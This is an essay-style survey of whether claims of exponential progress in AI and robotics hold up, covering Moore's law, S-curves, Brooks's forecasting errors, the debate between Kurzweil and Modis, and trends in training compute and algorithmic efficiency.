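# Exponentialism and Technological Hype: Are Claims of Rapid Progress in AI and Robotics Credible?

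## What it means to say that progress is exponential

Exponentialism is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's word for the mistake of basing a prediction on the belief that an exponential trend will continue. Brooks once directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT and founded the robot companies iRobot and Rethink Robotics. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he described seven common errors in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. In a magazine version published a month later, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he complained that many people suffer from "a severe case" of exponentialism.

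Hype, a looser term, means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Hype and exponentialism often occur together, but they are different faults. A company can exaggerate what its robot does today without extrapolating a trend, and a forecaster can extrapolate a trend too far without making the forecast public. A hyped claim can still turn out to be true.

Claims of exponential progress are hard to judge partly because "exponential" has an exact meaning, but many people use it to mean only "very fast".

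### Two growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of two years, the quantity grows about 41% a year and reaches 32 times its starting value after ten years. Speed is no part of the definition. Savings that earn 2% a year also grow exponentially, and they take 35 years to double.

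People usually draw such growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A straight line on this chart therefore means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. The doubling time is getting shorter if the line bends upward and longer if it bends downward. Even when the line bends downward, the quantity may still grow by more each year than it did the year before.

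Most things that grow run into limits sooner or later. The simplest model of growth toward a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling, r sets the pace of early growth and e is the constant 2.718. The quantity x grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − x/K). While x is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1, and the curve is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/r. As x approaches K, that term shrinks toward zero and growth stops. The inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and starts to fall, is halfway to the ceiling.

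Suppose an exponential and an S-curve both start at 1 and double every year at first, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | about 31 |
| 8 | 256 | about 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | about 891 |

In year 5 the gap is 3%, which could easily be within ordinary measurement error. By year 10 the S-curve has just passed its inflection point and is at half the exponential's value. By year 13 the exponential is more than nine times as high. A forecast that extended the exponential trend from year 5 would have been fairly accurate for two or three years and then badly wrong.

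### Moore's law

The best-known example of exponential progress is Moore's law. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, drew a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The points showed how many components (such as transistors and resistors) a chip held when the cost per component was lowest. The earliest point, for 1959, represented a single component rather than a chip, so Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, a doubling each year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended the doubling to predict 65,000 components in 1975, and the forecast held. In 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, the version that became famous. The average microprocessor had 2,308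 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, which works out to a doubling every 2.03 years. Prices also fell steeply: Kressel writes for the OECD that a single transistor sold for a dollar in 1960, while a chip with a billion transistors now costs under three dollars.

Moore's law held partly because chip makers came to treat it as a timetable, not because any law of nature required it. Brooks recounts that every memory manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect the next size of chip, and had to have samples ready by then or fall behind. Computer designers could plan a machine around parts that did not exist yet. Because the prediction helped to make itself true, Moore's law does not by itself prove that technology simply improves at a steady rate.

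Whether Moore's law has ended depends on what one measures. In *Moore’s Law, past and future*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones tracked the smallest area that a transistor takes up. Transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, then grew a little more slowly, and has clearly levelled off with the newest generation of chips. Jones concludes that Moore's law in its strict sense has ended. Hutcheson (2025), who championed the law for more than 40 years, bases the same conclusion on cost in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, because a given area of silicon wafer is becoming more expensive faster than transistor density is increasing. Both findings are consistent with the transistor counts up to 2021, which measure transistors per chip rather than density or cost. Moore himself remarked, as quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that the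 name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who calls progress in AI exponential may be making any of four claims:

1. Some quantity has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on growing exponentially.
3. Its growth is accelerating.
4. Its growth brings an equal growth in usefulness or economic effect.

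Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

The claim about the past is the easiest to check, but checking it requires more than a starting point and an end point. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014) gives an example. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had criticised claims of exponential trends in computing. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that in 1967 he had used a computer that cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions a second, and that he had recently bought one for $2,000 that ran a billion. A critic can accept that this is an enormous improvement and still doubt that it was exponential, because an S-curve and many other shapes can pass through the same two points.

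A claim that exponential growth will continue needs a reason to expect its causes to persist. Moore gave one: he calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at tolerances manufacturers already achieved, and judged that existing optical techniques could produce such densities. He also called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" and limited his forecast to ten years. Such a forecast can still fail, but other engineers can check its premises. Brooks uses "exponentialism" for the habit of extending a line on a chart without such premises, which leaves only the past trend to check.

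Strictly, acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A steady exponential does not accelerate in this sense, even though it gets steeper on an ordinary chart. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long historical series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed and concluded that growth was faster than exponential. A broader version of the claim concerns technology as a whole. In *Technology over the long run*, Roser (2023) points out that 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire, while only 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the moon landing. This comparison shows that change has become faster, but it does not yield a doubling time, because there is no common unit for measuring fire and spaceflight.

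The claim about usefulness matters most to people outside the laboratory, and it is the easiest to assume without argument. Nobody buys a computer for its transistor count. For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also switched faster, and from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s computing power doubled about every two years, as transistor counts did. After that, manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer run each one faster without overheating it, and the growth of raw computing power slowed substantially, as Jones's essay on Soft Machines describes. Better software and specialised chips made up some of the difference. So the relationship between transistor count and computing speed changed, even though the two are closely linked. Many more steps separate computing speed from, say, the output of an economy, and the relationship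 can change at any of them.

An early forecast shows how quickly the four claims can merge. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction had been doubling at a regular rate. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he turned this pattern into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, extended it to human thought, and finally predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The coal figures may have been accurate, but they could not support these broader claims.

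### Language models, benchmarks and robots that learn

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends more on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, than on rules written by a programmer. In training, developers feed the network vast amounts of text, have it guess the next word or piece of a word, and adjust the parameters after each batch to make the correct continuation more probable. Further training, on examples of good answers and on rewards for correct ones, turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions, writes software and works through problems. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools and allowed to act, inspect the result and act again. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

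How sudden the progress towards such models seems depends a good deal on the starting date one chooses. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, traces them back through a 2012 breakthrough in labelling images to the first computational models of neurons in 1943.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, on which researchers score AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years can be compared. However, a percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot pass 100 and must eventually flatten out even if the systems keep improving at the same pace. To see growth beyond that point, researchers need harder tasks or an open-ended scale, such as the length of the jobs that a system can finish. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*,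 the International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the real world.

Robot learning applies neural networks to movement. In its most common form, imitation learning, people demonstrate a task many times, often by controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation). Each record contains the robot's camera and sensor readings, the instruction in words ("put the cup in the sink") and the movements that followed. Training then makes the network more likely to produce the demonstrated movements when given those images and that instruction. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) describes this procedure and notes that the network typically predicts a short run of movements at once. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things and is rewarded for success.

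Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) gives the example of OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. People had to record each of those demonstrations, whereas most of the text used to train language models already existed. That difference alone is a reason not to assume that a trend in software also holds in robotics.

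### Three positions

Fisher and Severini divide the people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect it to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it will. They hold that the two groups disagree mainly about the history of technological change and only secondarily about the technology. This seems half right. People do rely on different views of the past when they predict the next ten years, but measurement can settle whether a quantity has doubled on schedule, whatever anyone's philosophy of history.

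Critics of extrapolation, including Brooks, argue that rapid progress in AI and robotics comes in bursts that run into physical, technical or economic limits, so past trends are a poor basis for prediction. Defenders reply that the measured trends have continued despite many announcements that they were over, and that new methods tend to take over where old ones stall, so the best available guess is that a trend will continue. A third position accepts that capability may grow very fast, but holds that firms, households and whole economies will still take decades to put it to use.

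## The case against extrapolating trends

Few critics of extrapolation dispute that computers have improved enormously. They object to turning that record into a forecast, and Brooks's 2017 essay remains a convenient catalogue of their objections. The version in MIT Technology Review lists seven errors:

1. Overestimating and underestimating. People overrate what a technology will do in the short run and underrate what it will do in the long run, a pattern called Amara's law after Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future.
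2. Imagining magic. Nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far from anything in existence, so people talk as if it had none.
3. Confusing performance with competence. A machine does one task well, and people credit it with everything a person who could do that task would know.
4. Suitcase words. A word like "learning" covers many different abilities, and people who hear of success at one assume the rest.
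5. Exponentials. People expect a curve to keep rising because it has risen so far.
6. Hollywood scenarios. Forecasters drop one new invention into an otherwise unchanged world, although the world would adapt while the invention developed.
7. Speed of deployment. People expect machinery to spread as fast as a software update.

People can easily make several of these errors at once. Someone watches a robot fold a shirt, hears that it "learned" to do so, and assumes it could do any housework. They then remember that computing power used to double every two years and conclude that most homes will have such a robot by the end of the decade.

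Amara's law is the least useful item on the list for judging a forecast, because it fits almost any outcome unless someone specifies how long the long run is. Brooks illustrates the law with GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978, the US government nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and the military first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. Airlines and power grids now depend on it. In 2017, Brooks thought people were overestimating AI in the short run and probably underestimating it in the long run, but he also asked how long the long run is.

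### The iPod forecast

Brooks's main example of exponentialism is a mistake of his own. While raising money for his laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how much storage Apple's iPod offered for $400 or less. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He wrote that extending the trend to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more than $400.

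Brooks's arithmetic doesn't quite match his table, which shows four doublings in five years, or one every 15 months. At that pace, storage would double eight more times in ten years, reaching about 41,000 gigabytes (160 × 2⁸). To reach 160,000, it would have to double every year (160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 164,000). A wrong date may explain the mismatch. *Technology and Other Trends*, a set of 2008 slides by Brooks, puts the 10-gigabyte model in mid-2003, which makes the doubling time close to one year. Moving one data point by about a year therefore changes the ten-year forecast fourfold. Both forecasts were far off, the lower by a factor of 160 and the higher by a factor of 640.

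Brooks had also made the forecast in print. His 2004 MIT Technology Review column, *The Other Exponentials*, projected that a pocket device would hold 20 million gigabytes within 20 years, enough for a teenager to carry every film ever made. The column noted that an iPod could already hold an average listener's whole music collection, but Brooks expected collections to grow along with storage. He explained in 2017 that the trend had collapsed once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. In his account, an exponential can stop at a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to continue it. The reason this one stopped was already visible in customers' habits in 2004, but not in the storage figures.

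A second extrapolation in the column was wrong in the opposite direction. Reading one base pair of DNA had cost $10 in 1990 and would soon cost a cent, so Brooks calculated that sequencing a human genome should cost $32,000 by 2020. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the actual cost that year below $1,000. Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts, a possibility that the word "exponentialism" tends to obscure.

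In 2017, Brooks considered the success of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) an isolated event that had been 30 years in the making. More such events might come, but no law determined how often. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) noted that an early S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, and speculated that AI might stagnate for another 40 or 50 years. AI instead advanced over the following nine years. Not knowing the shape of a curve is no better a reason to predict a stall than to predict a boom.

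### A fast exponential with too far to go

Some exponential gains are real but still disappoint. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large integers much faster than a conventional computer. The algorithm caused excitement because RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can find the prime factors of a large public number. The smallest such numbers in use have 1,024 binary digits, or bits.

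Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, traced progress in factoring numbers with quantum computers. In 2001 a group at IBM factored 15, a four-bit number. By late 2024 the record was 35 bits, which allows numbers up to about 34 billion. The largest factored number had therefore doubled 31 times in 23 years, or once every nine months, much faster than Moore's law. But a 1,024-bit number is another 989 doublings away. Brooks says that could take another 500 years, though at the rate his figures imply, it would take about 730.

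A doubling time is of little use for predicting when a goal will be reached unless we also know how many doublings remain. Even with a doubling time as short as nine months, a goal hundreds of doublings away would take more than a century to reach.

The calculation also depends on what one counts. A number gains one bit each time it doubles, so exponential growth in the number is linear growth in its length, here 31 extra bits in 23 years. If the length instead grows exponentially, going from 4 to 35 bits takes a little over three doublings, one every 7.4 years, and reaching 1,024 bits takes fewer than five more, or about 36 years. Both curves pass through the same two points, but the dates they give for 1,024 bits are some seven centuries apart.

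Brooks has a better reason for pessimism about quantum computers than either curve provides. Errors build up in quantum bits, and the known ways of correcting them slow the machine down. He doubts that anyone could find a new method, test it and bring it into production at scale within ten years. Other engineers can check that argument. If somebody did find such a method, the old trend would not help predict further progress.

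### Why robots cannot shrink as transistors did

Some forecasters expect humanoid robots to get cheaper as computers did, until their labour costs pennies an hour. Brooks's *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) argues that the comparison fails on physical grounds. A digital circuit only has to register whether a current is flowing, so halving the current doesn't change the answer as long as enough electrons remain to detect. Engineers halved it about 22 times, reducing the current by a factor of about 4 million (2²²), and each reduction let them use less material.

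A robot that lifts boxes can't keep shrinking, because the boxes don't get any lighter. Brooks guesses that today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be to move the things people move. If so, their size could be halved twice, and their price could perhaps fall to a quarter of what it is now.

This argument about size is hard to fault, but it doesn't cover every way robots could get cheaper. Larger production runs lower prices without shrinking anything, and Brooks's 2008 slides predict that robots will get cheaper where computation can replace mechanical precision. Software can also make the same hardware more useful. The slides compare a Stanford cart that covered 20 metres in six hours in 1979 with a run of 200 kilometres in six hours in 2005. That works out to a doubling every two years, so this measure of robot performance kept pace with Moore's law for a quarter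 of a century.

The distance the vehicle could cover in six hours could not have kept growing at this rate for much longer. The vehicle averaged 33 kilometres an hour in 2005, and two more doublings would bring it to motorway speed. Another 26 years of the trend would have it covering 2 million kilometres in six hours. Physical limits like this let critics estimate where a trend must stop, which they usually cannot do. For robot prices, they have only Brooks's guess, and his separate doubts about touch and hands concern what robots can do rather than their prices.

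### Judging from one performance

A forecast also needs a starting point, and the critics think people tend to overestimate what machines can already do. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any of those questions. We can infer people's competence from their performance because human abilities come in familiar combinations, but Brooks argues that a machine's abilities may not.

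Current language models easily answer all of those questions, so the example is out of date. In 2025 Brooks applied the same reasoning to these models. He argued that people who speak fluently can usually reason and tell true from false, while language models can only predict likely next words. This claim was too strong, because predicting words is how the models produce text and doesn't settle what they can work out in the process. They now solve research problems whose answers nobody had written down. Brooks's general warning holds up better. A model can be excellent at one task and poor at a related one that any person would find easier, so each ability needs its own test.

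The inference is even shakier for robots, because most people see their performance only on video. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot handle, and that editing can make the robot look faster and more reliable than it is. Outsiders can at least try software for themselves, but Newman notes that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that the public, or even most AI researchers, can try.

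### Technology without limits

The error Brooks calls magic is named after the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. It glows without fire, plays church music, shows Newton his own *Principia* and does sums very quickly. Newton, who lived a century before Michael Faraday, would not know how it worked and so would not know its limits. He might well ask whether it could turn lead into gold, and he might not guess that it needs recharging.

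Brooks says he meets this attitude in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can act in the world as broadly as people do. When he doubts a claim, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be. He answers that this is not an argument, because nobody could ever refute it. He is right, but the same objection applies to skeptics, since a claim that AI will *never* do something can be just as impossible to test. A claim about a particular system can be tested if it specifies a task, a date and a measure of success.

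### Steam, and the trouble with winners

In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (November 2026), Brooks grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success" and compares them with steam power.

Steam engines came into wide use in 1712, pumping water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a separate condenser made them far more efficient, and they could drive mills and factories. Boats and locomotives followed, and by about 1838 a steamship could carry enough coal to cross an ocean with room left for a profitable cargo. The steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to generate electricity in one place and use it in another. For about two centuries, people kept finding new uses for steam. Around 1900, carmakers turned to other engines, and steam never suited aeroplanes or rockets. Power stations still use it, but inventors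 turned to other technologies to solve new problems.

Brooks expects progress in current machine learning to run out in the same way, though he says he doesn't know when, or how far it can go first. He argues that researchers should start on successors now, because new technologies take decades to become practical. Even the first of his four time scales, from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, takes ten to twenty years.

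That is sensible advice for a research funder, but it is weaker as an argument against a forecast. Mechanical power kept improving after 1900 as petrol engines and electric motors took over from steam. A forecast of better engines would therefore have been right, even though a forecast of steam in every new vehicle would have been wrong. Kurzweil relies on this distinction. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that a cascade of such curves, each building on the last, adds up to a lasting exponential.

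### Modis and the single S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis rejects the cascade. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. (The singularity is a hypothetical point, which Kurzweil puts in the mid-2040s, when technological change becomes fast enough to transform human life.) Modis's rule of thumb is that the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, comes no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. By the logistic formula, an S-curve at that level is already 13% below the matching exponential.

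Growth that has only just begun to look explosive would have at most an eightfold increase left, or fewer than three doublings, if it were always near that 13% mark. But 13% is an upper bound, and the ceiling may be far higher. A pure exponential also has no knee. On an ordinary chart, it seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends. Anyone who saw a knee in the chip data of 1975 and expected no more than an eightfold rise would have missed growth by a factor of millions.

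Modis deserves credit for giving dates, which most critics avoid. He compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology from 13 sources and fitted curves to their spacing. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, this put the peak rate of change around 1990. In 2012 Modis added that, if change has been following an S-curve, baby boomers will have seen more change than any generation before or after. Modis (2020) checked the forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033.

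The test is less decisive than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. A historian could choose the smartphone, or the neural networks of the 2010s. Modis himself suggests that the milestone of 2033 may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, so his sceptical curve leaves room for a burst of progress in the fields in dispute.

### The complexity brake

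AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes a 2011 argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that the difficulty of the research limits progress toward human-level AI. Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to create this software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, which Allen thought unlikely.

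He thought so because of what he and his co-author Mark Greaves called the complexity brake. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes their explanation that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Each step forward takes more work than the one before, so the science of the mind cannot keep pace with improvements in chip speed.

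Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that engineers can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, and the field took a different route, but the reply identified the weak premise in Allen's argument. The brake Allen described slows understanding, and capability turned out to need much less understanding than he supposed. Developers of language models trained large networks on data without waiting for a theory of cognition, and they still understand poorly how the finished networks work.

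A related argument is that machines might not be able to keep designing better machines. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor at level √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own level, so improvement would stop. This conclusion depends on the assumption of a square, which Naam does not support with any measurement. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, the AI could design its equal. Nobody can determine which assumption is true, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

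Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, criticises language models rather than the idea of rapid progress. These models write one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a small chance e of introducing an error that is never corrected, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 pieces, that is about 37%, and it keeps falling as answers get longer. LeCun concludes that AI needs systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. The formula is correct, but the assumption that errors are never corrected has not held up, because models now check their work and go back when they notice mistakes. His point about the physical world matters more for robots, which have to act in it.

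### Limits without dates

These arguments make a strong case that any given trend will end, but a much weaker one about when. Brooks gives no date for machine learning. Allen's date rested on the assumption that AI would need a science of the brain, or something equally hard to get, and Modis's rests on a list of milestones that another historian might draw up differently. The warning that every exponential stops is true even in the years when the exponential continues. It counts heavily against a forecast that needs 30 more doublings, but hardly at all against one that needs two unless the critic can also say where the limit is.

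In *AI: great expectations*, Brooks (1988) made fun of two old predictions that have since largely come true. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, impressed by a computer that could multiply 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second, predicted automatic stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962, by Brooks's account, the Stanford professor Bernard Widrow expected neural networks to make programming obsolete within a year, because users would talk to them in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he conceded that machines now take dictation and translate, and that writing programs on request is among the most successful uses of language models. He also admitted that he had overstated what Widrow wrote. He still maintains that neither man had grounds for his claim at the time, since the machines that fulfilled it needed decades of research and, in Widrow's case, more than a billion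 times as many adjustable weights. That defence seems fair, but the 1988 column would have led readers to think the predictions themselves were foolish, when the only problem was their timing.

Some sceptics go further than Brooks and hold that nobody should worry about a technology that nobody knows how to build. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in a 2026 video that claims of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless because they assume that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, when no one can specify the operations this would take. Hattiangadi reasons that anyone who could would already have done it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this argument "proves too much", because it would apply equally to every technology that does not yet exist. It would therefore also undermine economists' growth forecasts,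 which depend on future inventions.

His historical example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and Szilard and Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis, since no such weapon existed.

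Häggström's reply defeats the blanket dismissal, though it works better against Hattiangadi than against Brooks, who says he would like AGI to exist and objects mainly to untestable claims about it. The reply does not make any particular date for AGI more likely. Forecasters could not have predicted Szilard's idea by extending a trend, and the 1939 letter was persuasive because physicists had by then split uranium in the laboratory. Anyone who forecasts rapid progress in AI needs similar evidence.

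## The case for extrapolating trends

The best-known argument for extrapolation is Ray Kurzweil's claim that a series of S-curves can add up to a lasting exponential. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that a new curve should begin as an old one flattens, because researchers have more reason to look for a new method of computing as the current one nears its limit.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, starting with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. Relays replaced electromechanical machines, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the line kept rising through every change. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies, so its end would not stop the longer trend.

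He also claimed that the growth rate itself was rising. By his figures, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He attributed this to feedback, in which engineers use each generation of computers to design the next and success attracts more money.

Kurzweil's law depends on how promptly a new technology replaces one that has stalled. Suppose each technology improves performance 1,000-fold over 20 years and then stalls. If a successor is always ready, performance doubles every two years for as long as successors keep coming. If each successor comes ten years late, the average doubling time rises to three years, with a decade of no progress between technologies. The mathematics of S-curves does not guarantee that successors will arrive on time.

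Recent chip data do not show the doubling time getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This is slower than the rate Kurzweil reported in 2001. If AI has progressed faster than that, the reasons must be mostly something other than the price of chips.

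### The measured inputs

Most people who extrapolate AI trends today rely more on measurements of what goes into the models than on a law of history. The best-known measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI publishes most of the estimates in the table below. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic efficiency, and *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates the price of a fixed level of performance.

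| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | × 5 | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | × 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | × 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | × 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed to reach a given capability | ÷ 6 | 4.6 months |
| Price of a given level of performance | ÷ 13 | 3.2 months |

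The first, second and fourth rows are consistent with each other. If a training budget grows 3.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, compute grows 5.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. Company accounts also show spending rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

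Outsiders now find the trend in training compute hard to check, though. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A fivefold annual rise would have put the record near 2.5 × 10²⁷ a year after that release. Developers rarely publish these figures, so one of them may well have done a larger run without disclosing it, but the trend may also have slowed.

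Gains in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale so they could compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later.

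Forecasters often multiply the two trends and call the result effective compute. If compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms use it six times more efficiently, effective compute grows 30-fold each year. On these figures, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the growth (log 6 / log 30 ≈ 0.53). *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a larger share of overall progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% or 80%.

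Roodman and Bye measured price by finding the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suspect that companies charge a premium at first, until competition forces prices down.

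Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall in prices at five- to tenfold and cites earlier studies with estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices also reflect profit margins and investors' willingness to cover losses, so they are a looser measure of technology than compute is. Still, in all of these estimates, prices fall far faster than chips improve.

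### Forecasts based on compute alone

Many AI forecasts start with a projection of how much compute developers will use and convert it into capability at a rate inferred from past models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026), which is a reason to distrust that conversion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

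Kaplan went further and thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. He still thought compute mattered, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

A forecast based only on compute will therefore tend to underestimate progress. Over three years, fivefold annual growth in compute gives a factor of 125, while 30-fold annual growth in effective compute gives 27,000. A chip shortage would also slow progress less than such a forecast implies. If Kaplan is right, algorithmic gains matter more than compute, but they are harder to measure. Outsiders can count data centres and chip sales, but they have to infer algorithmic gains from finished models or rely on companies' claims.

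His evidence has gaps. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a claim about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out the largest ones having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Other developers may also still need much more compute than Anthropic for the same result. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

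### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made an argument similar to Kurzweil's chain, but over years rather than decades. Todd expected four drivers of progress to keep working through 2028. Two of them, pretraining on text and reinforcement learning, are stages of training. The other two, used after training, are letting a model compute for longer before it answers and building better software for running it as an agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that all four were still working.

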